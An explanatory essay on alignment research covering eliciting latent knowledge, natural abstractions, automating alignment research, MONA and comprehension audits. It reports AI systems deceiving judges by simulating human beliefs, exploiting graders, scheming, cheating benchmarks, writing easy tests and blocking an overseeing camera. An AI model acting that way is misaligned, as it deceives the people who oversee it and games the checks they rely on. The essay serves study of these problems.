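When an agent improves its model of the world, its original goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that tries to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which mean the same in any model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and a reading is only a proxy for that.

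He proposes translating the goal instead. Let U give a score to each state of the old model, and let φ match each state of the new model with a state of the old one. The score of a new state s is then

U(φ(s)).

He chooses the translation φ that lets each model imitate the other most closely. If the agent translates a state, predicts the result of an action and translates back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would without translating.

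De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. A computer search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

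However, the ends are easy to match because the agent can see them. The search matched the middle square of the new five-square corridor about equally with the second and third squares of the old four-square one. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, this translation would give full credit for the second square of the new corridor and about half credit for the middle one. Whether that is right depends on why the designers chose the second square, and neither model contains the reason. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

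Mathematicians who vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis could at least read every definition in it. Nobody can yet do the same for a goal stated in terms of an AI system's learned model of the world.

### Wanting things that nobody can see

A mother who wants her son to be happy can't observe his happiness. She infers it from his face and what he tells her, but she would not be content with a miserable son who always managed to smile. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values generally work like this. They depend on what statisticians call latent variables, which are things in a person's model of the world that the person infers rather than observes.

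Feedback from a judge therefore measures the judge's estimate of what they value, which can be wrong. Wentworth imagines an AI system that learns what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. He would much prefer the same world without the genocide, but he probably wouldn't notice it in the pictures, so he would rank the two worlds about the same. *the pointers problem distilled* concludes that a system trained only on such rankings will optimise people's estimates of what they value, and may treat suffering they can't see as acceptable.

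A person's latent variables may also match nothing in a better model. Someone may want her grandmother's spirit to be at peace. If there are no spirits, her wish refers to nothing in a more accurate model, though the model may include things she would care about almost as much, such as whether people remember her grandmother kindly. Happiness presumably exists, but it might be several different states that usually occur together. The mother would then have to decide which of them she had wanted for her son. Chemists had a similar difficulty translating "phlogiston", but they only had to work out what someone had meant, whereas the translator here has to work out what someone would want after learning that her concepts don't match reality.

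### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, start from a case where everybody understands the standard. A vault contains a diamond, a camera, and many locks and other devices too complicated for a person to operate. An AI system operates them to protect the diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, uses recent footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show. People rate the predicted footage, and the system looks for actions that lead to footage they would rate highly.

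The system may find actions that let a thief take the diamond and put a perfect picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage would still show the diamond, so people would approve the actions. They could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on an arms race between people and their own security system.

To forecast the footage, the predictor almost certainly had to work out that a picture would cover the lens, so its internal calculations should contain information about the theft. To get at that information, people might train a reporter, an extra part that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on cases where they could be sure of the answer. For example, they could have a much weaker AI operate the vault, so that any tampering would be obvious.

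But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's model that corresponds to the diamond's position and puts it into words. The predictor may have no variable for "in the room", but it may track what is at every point in space, and the translator can check whether the diamond is at any point inside the vault. A human simulator instead infers from the predicted footage what a person who watched it would believe.

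| What happens | What the camera shows | People's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief covers the lens with a crooked photograph and takes it | A crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

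People can't detect a theft when the picture still looks perfect, so they leave such cases out of the training. The two reporters give the same answers in all other cases. If training measures the share of answers that differ from people's, both reporters score zero, so the score can't be used to choose between them, even with more cases of the same sort.

Mistakes in people's answers make the problem worse, because they reward the human simulator over the direct translator. If people are wrong about 1% of training cases, a perfect direct translator disagrees with them in those cases, while a perfect human simulator always agrees. Until the mid-1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that babies could not feel pain as adults do. A reporter trained on those surgeons' answers about whether patients were in pain would have scored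 better by repeating their belief than by reporting the truth.

### Can a better-informed judge tell the reporters apart?

Christiano and colleagues test ideas for training the reporter by playing a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker tries to describe a possible world where that method produces the human simulator. Several of the methods amount to giving the judge more knowledge.

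The builder might have one person operate the vault and try to fool another who is observing. The operator knows what she did, so she can give the right answer even when the observer would get it wrong. If she exploits one of a hundred software flaws that people could think of, the observer may think of three others and miss it. This method defeats a reporter that imitates the observer. But another bad reporter could check all hundred flaws and still miss an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

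The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people new science, so that they understand such attacks too. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding an explanation that people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold might predict how proteins fold with a fraction of the computation needed by a system that could explain why each one folds as it does. This is premise 4 stated in terms of computation. If the same is true of the knowledge behind the attack, even the best-taught judge would miss the tampering.

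Finally, people might skip the science and adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But that model might not contain anything called a diamond or a thief, so people would have excellent predictions of the footage and no obvious way to answer the original question. Christiano and colleagues think the right match between the model and everyday things might "click into place" once people found it, perhaps after a few years of study, but they can't yet describe how people would recognise it in every case.

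They also consider choosing between the reporters by how they work. A human simulator has to include a whole model of what people believe, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, so training could favour the simpler reporter. This works while the predictor is small. But as the predictor's model becomes larger and stranger, the dictionary may grow while the model of human belief does not, so the human simulator could eventually become simpler.

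The breaker wins by describing any consistent world in which a method fails, however unlikely, so these counterexamples don't show that real training would usually produce a human simulator. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even in the worst case. But the vault example shows that a judge may be able to state exactly what she cares about, in words the AI system understands, and still have no reason to trust its answer.

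### What researchers have achieved since

The Alignment Research Center, which published the vault problem, has since changed its approach. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of the center's researchers, describes a plan to estimate how often a network will behave catastrophically by analysing its internal structure, without waiting for examples of bad behaviour. This plan still needs a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the work. The center has also hoped to detect when a result looks good for the wrong reason, as when the camera shows a diamond only because a picture of one is in front of it, but according to the same account, nobody has yet managed to state this hope as a precise conjecture.

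Other researchers have had some success getting hidden information out of real language models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The most effective way to uncover the hidden facts was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple probes of a model's internal activations recovered the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

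In these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer, so they could tell when a method had found it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model represents some other feature more prominently than truth. Some of the methods tested learn from easy questions with known answers, and others use no answers and look for consistent patterns in the model. The methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers added a remark that some character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points.

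In another test, they asked for the factual accuracy of public statements. The answers from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In both tests, the methods picked up what somebody believes instead of what is true, which looks like a small version of the vault problem. The models had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Larger models may represent the truth more clearly, but they may do the same for people's beliefs. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has the right answers, such a failure could go unnoticed until it causes a disaster.

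These methods also depend on the model already having the judge's concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The researchers did not tell the model about this preference, and their method did no better than guessing. This shows that a judge with an unusual standard has to supply some examples of it.

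*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to explain a model's internal activations without asking the model any particular question. One copy of the model describes its activations in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The researchers tried the method on a model that secretly exploited automated graders by giving answers they overrate. It had learned which answers these were from documents about an invented study. AI auditors using the descriptions could discover what the model was doing without seeing its training data.

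This comes closer to reporting what a model knows, since nobody had to think of the right question. But the descriptions often include false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text. The researchers also can't check directly whether a description matches what the model believes. So when they measured whether a model suspected a test, they made the tests more realistic and confirmed that the descriptions mentioned testing less often, or at least no more often, than before.

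The reconstructions captured only about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Some of the rest may be unimportant, but it may also include things that ordinary words describe badly. The researchers kept the descriptions readable by first training the model on ordinary summaries. In some early runs without this step, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. So a description can preserve what a network represents and still be useless to a judge. New words for a model's concepts might help, if people could learn them.

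*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good the oversight is, then asking it once deployed to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This could encourage the model to use knowledge that ordinary evaluators lack. But the model has to extrapolate from the evaluators in its training to an ideal one that nobody has encountered, and a judge who knows less than the ideal evaluator can't easily tell whether the model has extrapolated correctly.

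### Do different minds find the same concepts?

The vault problem would be much easier if an AI system's model contained something close to the human concept of a diamond. Wentworth has argued that this is likely. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world itself makes some summaries useful, so very different minds will tend to discover the same ones.

A tank of gas contains more than 10²³ molecules, for example, but an engineer who wants to know how it will drive a turbine needs little more than its temperature, pressure and volume. Collisions between the molecules scramble almost everything else. If X is the exact state of the gas, S is the summary and Y is what happens to the turbine, then approximately

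P(Y | X) = P(Y | S).

Someone who knows S can predict Y about as well as someone who knows the position of every molecule. An AI system with better physics would still have good reason to use temperature because it saves so much work. De Blanc's agent might therefore find temperature in its new model even though atoms were no longer basic.

Children provide some evidence for this. They learn what "dog" means from a few examples, which are far too few to rule out every other way of grouping the animals and objects around them. Dogs are therefore probably a group that children can already notice. AlphaZero provides further evidence, because its network developed many human chess concepts without seeing a human game.

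However, the hypothesis is about which concepts are useful for prediction, and people care about some things for other reasons. A system might predict behaviour very well without distinguishing a person who agrees freely from one who agrees because she sees no alternative. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that people already have all the useful concepts. In 1930 nobody had thought of the chlorine cycle, although it is as much a part of nature as temperature is.

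Researchers have tried to measure whether AI systems converge. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations come to resemble each other, even when one network learned from pictures and another from text. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis and suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

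One test of this uses pictures paired with texts about them. For each picture, a researcher finds the ten other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly. She then finds the ten other texts that a language model represents most similarly to the matching text, and counts how many pairs appear in both lists. With 1,024 pairs, the lists from unrelated models would overlap by about 1% (10/1,023). Other measures compare how all the items are arranged, including how far apart they are.

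Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the overall measures tend to exaggerate the similarity of large models. A larger model uses more numbers to represent each item, which leaves more room for chance resemblances. It also has more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer matched their texts, and found the score τ that shuffled pairs exceeded only about 5% of the time. They then adjusted each real score s, on a scale with a maximum of 1, to

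(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or to zero if s was below τ. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to the vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure, but stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly represent the same things as alike, but they found little evidence that the models also match in how far apart they place those things.

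Researchers still disagree about this result. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that Gröger and colleagues' correction for the best match between layers could have removed the overall trend, so they consider the wider question open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge overwhelming, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what they are converging to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found them most alike in how they processed their input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on its measure), which suggests that some of the similarity comes from how people build the models.

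Even strong convergence would not show that the models had found the true structure of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. The models also learned from human writing and from pictures that people chose to take, so they might agree because they learned human concepts. That would help a judge who wants to ask about diamonds, but it is weak evidence about a system that has gone beyond its human sources.

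Agreement about neighbours is also less useful to a judge than it may seem. A real diamond and a convincing fake are neighbours in almost any representation, because they are alike in nearly every way. The judge needs the model to represent the one difference she cares about, and two models could have the same lists of neighbours even if neither represents that difference.

### Asking only about what people already care about

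Christiano and colleagues reply to much of this by arguing that people may need only honest answers to plain questions, such as whether they will be alive and healthy. People may not need an AI system to explain its concepts or to answer questions about strange borderline cases. If a plan makes it unclear whether someone still counts as alive, something has already gone wrong, and people can reject the plan without settling the question.

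The reply works well for CFCs. An engineer in 1930 could have asked, "Will this gas cause more people to get cancer?" A system that understood the chlorine cycle and answered honestly could have said yes, and she would not have needed to know why. She would have had to ask about the whole world over many decades and weigh the cancers against the food poisoning that refrigerators prevent, but she had the concepts to do that.

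The reply works even for some mistaken concepts, because a question can still be useful when the theory behind it is wrong. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the system's model of the world includes viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the system to answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people explain by miasma. If a poisoner had chosen the same ten guests, the system should answer that miasma was not the cause.

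A harm is harder to ask about when nobody has named it. In 1974 Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after a senior scientist's unwanted advances made her ill. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no accepted term for what had happened. She said she had left for personal reasons, and the state turned her down. The following year, women who met to discuss her case came up with the term "sexual harassment". The philosopher Miranda Fricker later used the case to show how people can suffer when they lack a shared concept.

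A judge in 1970 who asked only about wages and accidents would have missed this harm. If she had asked whether people were distressed or dreaded going to work, she could have found it without the term. Many unnamed harms probably show up as pain, fear or illness. But distress has many causes, and without the concept the judge might not have seen that these cases shared a cause, or known what to do about them.

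For harms that people can't yet describe, Christiano and colleagues suggest that people rely on their future selves. A person judges only what happens to her over the next day or so, and chooses which possible future version of herself she would trust to judge the day after. That version chooses another, and so on, until one of them understands enough to judge the distant consequences. The AI system predicts what these future selves would decide and acts on it now. Such a system in 1930 would have predicted the objections of people who had learned about the ozone layer, even though nobody had those objections yet.

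This assumes that the system can keep people safe while they learn, and that the learning goes well. Christiano and colleagues recognise that it could go wrong without the people involved noticing. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and he replies "7" because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the system's explanation, because people have no better account of such a choice. But if the machines had made Bob name Paris as the capital of France, the explanation that he had learned this at school would be plainly false.

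A single nudged number does no harm, but people make many small choices for no particular reason, such as which article to read first or whom to sit beside, and thousands of nudges to these choices could change what a person believes. "Randomness" would be an acceptable answer each time, much as each shift in a debater's reports can be too small to challenge. The person would later be a poor judge of what had happened, because the nudges would have shaped her standards too. People the system had never influenced could provide a comparison, but they would also need to understand what it had done.

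## What is left when there is no proof and no test?

A government considering a treaty on AI can't state the treaty's success as a theorem, and it can't sign the treaty many times to see what usually happens, so someone has to weigh the arguments. The same is true of most philosophy and much alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. For example, nobody can safely test whether a method that keeps today's systems under control would still work on a system that could kill everyone if the method failed.

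### Research that people can judge only by thinking

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can evaluate some work just by checking whether a number, such as a program's speed, has gone up. In normal science they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes or whether the mathematics is correct. Research is conceptual if people can't evaluate it mainly through experiments or formal methods and have to rely on "just thinking about it". Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, forecasts of the future and some political debate. He thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress in these areas than in science.

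On this definition, research can take a lot of abstract thought without being conceptual. Einstein reached general relativity largely by thinking, but astronomers could test it by measuring how the sun bends starlight. A forecast about superintelligent AI could be based on hundreds of experiments and still be conceptual if nobody could test the final step. Research can stop being conceptual when someone finds a test, as happened with the ancient question of whether matter is made of atoms.

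Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable part of alignment research first. AI researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to judge the rest, such as debate, tools for looking inside models, and studies of whether a system that is honest on checkable tasks is also honest on others. He considers it an open question how much aids to human judges can help. For instance, he thinks it seems hard to use them to help average online crowd workers evaluate new string theory research.

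Some research on judging can be checked. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes nine AI agents that looked for better ways to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. After 800 hours and about $18,000, their best method had closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on the right answers. The researchers could measure this because they had the right answers and withheld them from training. Researchers could test Carlsmith's crowd workers in a similar way, using papers that physicists have already judged.

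Going from there to work that no physicist can judge requires extrapolation. As the problem of the diamond in the vault shows, a system that tells people what they would believe can pass every test for which they know the answer. Carlsmith's plan therefore depends heavily on preventing or detecting scheming, in which an AI system deliberately misleads people to gain power. A scheming system might also withhold its best research, leaving judges unable to evaluate it.

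Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that the danger exists even without scheming. They examine a plan in which people gradually hand over more of the research to AI agents, which write a safety case (an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe) for each new generation of agents. If human judges miss the agents' honest mistakes, they could conclude that a very dangerous system is safe. The mistakes could also accumulate. If each of ten generations depended on an independent judgement with a 95% chance of being right, all ten judgements would be right only about 60% of the time.

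### What AI agents can do when success has a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again.

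On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. That mean falls to zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

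The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people never saw how their ideas performed and so could not improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study is good evidence that agents can find effective methods quickly when they have a reliable score that is easy to obtain, but weaker evidence that they have better ideas than people.

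The agents' methods were also mostly familiar. On sycophancy, 98% of them followed one published approach. Agents may do work like this faster and in greater volume than people can, but it doesn't require concepts that people lack.

Even here, somebody had to choose suitable benchmarks and look for cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those 39 an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that agents sometimes cheated brazenly and often raised the score while missing the point of the task. A single run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who read these records often formed false impressions.

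### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers can't learn from a benchmark score which questions are worth studying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can help with this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for experiments on AI safety, and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four researchers rated each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

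Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had rated at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both ratings. They limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. A model scored a point each time it preferred the same proposal as she did. Ratings by researchers who had not taken part in her discussions agreed with her preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other 18 scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could explain their results.

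With only 92 pairs, even 60% could be luck. If 19 models had each chosen by tossing a coin, there would have been more than a one in three chance that the best of them did this well. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which suggests some real ability. It also reached 69% on pairs of proposals written for different questions. On pairs written for the same question, models tended to favour the proposal that answered it more directly, although they and the human raters had been told not to focus on this. Such a bias may be fairly easy to correct.

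The two percentages also make the comparison with people look clearer than it is. Researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time before their discussions, hardly better than chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement after discussion reached 68% only when counting judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident, and 77% when Baig and colleagues also kept only the widest differences in rating. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that models had no chance to talk their answers over. One of the researchers behind the benchmark accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

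### What an expert's label can show

A label in this benchmark records which proposal an experienced researcher preferred. Nobody carried the proposals out, so the label doesn't show which would have led to better research. In 23% of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analysed, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about how well a technique would work in new situations. Experiments could settle many of those disagreements. In another 21%, the researchers disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality, which an experiment would not settle.

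Expert labels are useful for finding models that judge worse than experts. If a model picks proposals that misread earlier work, its score should fall. But a model that surpassed the experts would also disagree with them, and its score might fall too. If it picked an odd-looking proposal because it had identified an important idea that all ten researchers had missed, the benchmark would count the choice as a mistake, just as a grandmaster in the 1990s might have marked down a chess program's winning move. A score of 60% therefore can't show on its own whether a model has poor judgement or has identified something the researchers missed. Given the biases that Baig and colleagues found, poor judgement is much more likely for current models.

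Researchers can measure superhuman judgement when experiments provide the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research. A model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the level of the best human expert with 2.3 times less computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its score did not depend on anyone agreeing with its choice of experiments. Such models may already surpass experts at choosing experiments that produce a score, but nobody knows how to test whether they also surpass experts at choosing which problems matter.

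### The dispute over Leike's plan

Jan Leike proposed building AI systems just good enough to do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and then having them work on how to align more powerful systems. People would still have to evaluate the solutions, but Leike argued that this is easier than producing them.

One critic replied with a counting argument. Of all the possible ten-page documents that would persuade a human evaluator that they contain a good alignment proposal, only a small fraction would contain a correct one. If correctness depended on 20 further yes-or-no choices, for example, only about one persuasive document in a million would be correct. A system that searched for persuasive documents would therefore almost always find a wrong one.

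Christiano answered that the same argument applies to people. If it were right, almost everything human researchers wrote to convince each other would be persuasive but wrong, which he thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". The critic thought AI systems were different. A person can examine how she arrived at her own proposal, and an audience can often follow her reasoning, but an AI system might reach its proposal in a way unlike human thought and then write a human-sounding justification.

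Christiano's main objection was that the counting argument gives nearly the same answer however good the evaluators are. If they improved enough to reject 99.9% of the wrong documents that used to persuade them, wrong documents would still outnumber correct ones by about a thousand to one, by the critic's count. But it would be strange if such an improvement made no difference to whether people could safely delegate the work. The critic agreed that this was their real disagreement.

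Christiano seems right that counting documents can't settle the matter, because no producer picks at random from all the persuasive ones. The outcome depends on whether it is easier to do good work or to find a flaw that gets past the evaluators. Christiano thought fooling evaluators would be easier if they read quickly, but that doing good work would soon become easier if they took their time and had help from well-informed critics. That is plausible for much research, but it assumes that the critics can state the flaw in terms the evaluators understand. And if researchers agree at close to chance on a first reading, their judgement would have to improve a lot.

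Leike thought unaided people were unlikely to avoid accepting bad proposals, and put more hope in people with AI assistants. He also pointed out that accepting a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one, since a system can always write more. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is good, and a judge accepts 10% of the good ones and 0.1% of the bad. About nine in ten of the proposals she accepts will be bad. If she became strict enough to accept only 1% of the good proposals and none of the bad, the system would need to write more, but she could trust the ones she accepted.

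This works less well for superhuman research. A strict judge who rejects 99% of good proposals at random will eventually accept one. But if she rejects every proposal that depends on an unfamiliar idea, writing more such proposals won't help. She would be safe, but she would get only the research she can recognise with the concepts she already has.

Another exchange compared alignment with cryptography. Christiano said there was basically no question that people can recognise a good encryption system more easily than they can invent one. A critic guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth as much work as learning what makes such a system good, which included discovering the attacks it has to resist. People still had no proof that AES was secure.

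Someone who knows the attacks can check a design more easily than she could invent one, but her field may have needed decades to discover those attacks. Alignment research is much younger, and its researchers may not yet know most of the ways a proposal can fail. They would have to learn about these failures before their judgements deserved much confidence, whether the proposal came from a person or an AI system.

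### Rewarding only what the judge can foresee

One response is to stop training AI systems to pursue plans that their judges don't understand. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". When developers train a system by trial and error, each step normally gets credit for the rewards that follow it:

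ordinary training: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

MONA: r₁ + a₁

Here r₁ is the immediate reward for the step, and a₁ is the judge's rating of how promising the step looks. The judge may think as far ahead as she likes, but the system gets no credit for later results she did not foresee.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, it got a rating for the tests themselves and no credit for its program later passing them, so it had no reason to make them easy. In another experiment, a simple agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera was supposed to stop it after the first. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes, but MONA did not.

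MONA gives up some good plans along with the bad ones. Suppose a judge thinks step A is worth 5 and step B is worth 3, but B would eventually earn a reward of 10. Ordinary training would find B by trying it, while MONA would teach the system to choose A. Choosing A is right if B earns its 10 by deceiving whoever measures the result, but if B depends on a real discovery that the judge has not made, MONA loses the benefit of that discovery. A grandmaster rating each of AlphaZero's moves might likewise have marked down the bishop move that prepared a queen sacrifice.

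The judge can recover some of this loss by learning. If researchers try B in a safe setting and see why it works, she can approve it next time. The system can also explain B to her, but its explanation could be persuasive and false. MONA prevents tricks that need several steps, while misleading her this way may need only one. If the system's whole output is a ten-page alignment proposal and its reward is the judge's approval, training could still teach it to write whatever she finds convincing.

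### Testing whether staff understand

A developer could refuse to use AI-made research until its own staff understand it, instead of changing how systems learn. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a way to enforce this. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well than those who didn't.

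An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the team responsible for it. The team would answer without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. Nobody would have to know everything, but someone on the team would have to understand each key aspect. Together they would have to understand thoroughly the design, how the code behaves and how they did the work, and know the findings well. If they failed, they would have to stop developing that work and hold back any release that depended on it until they had fixed the problem. A team that failed repeatedly could lose permission to release anything.

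Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for advanced AI that requires this. The audits would take time from auditors and researchers, and a failed audit could delay a release while competitors went ahead. Auditors can save time by examining a sample. If staff failed to understand one piece of work in ten, auditing 50 randomly chosen pieces would almost certainly reveal the problem. But if auditors examined only one piece in 20, they would usually miss a single dangerous one, unless they had some way to tell which work was most important.

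Passing an audit would show that people can explain the work, but the work could still be wrong. Chemists could once explain phlogiston very well, though it doesn't exist. A team that learned about its project from the AI system that did the research might also repeat the system's mistakes fluently. An auditor could check for this by asking what result would prove the team wrong, or by changing a detail and asking what would happen.

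Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits mainly for the volume of AI-made research, which they expect to overwhelm people long before the ideas become too hard for experts to understand. They make an exception for the inner workings of models, where staff would only have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour as well as the rest of the industry can. Without this exception, developers would have to stop most of their current work, since nobody fully understands why large models behave as they do. But if an AI system improved its successor using a new idea about those causes, staff could pass the audit without understanding the idea.
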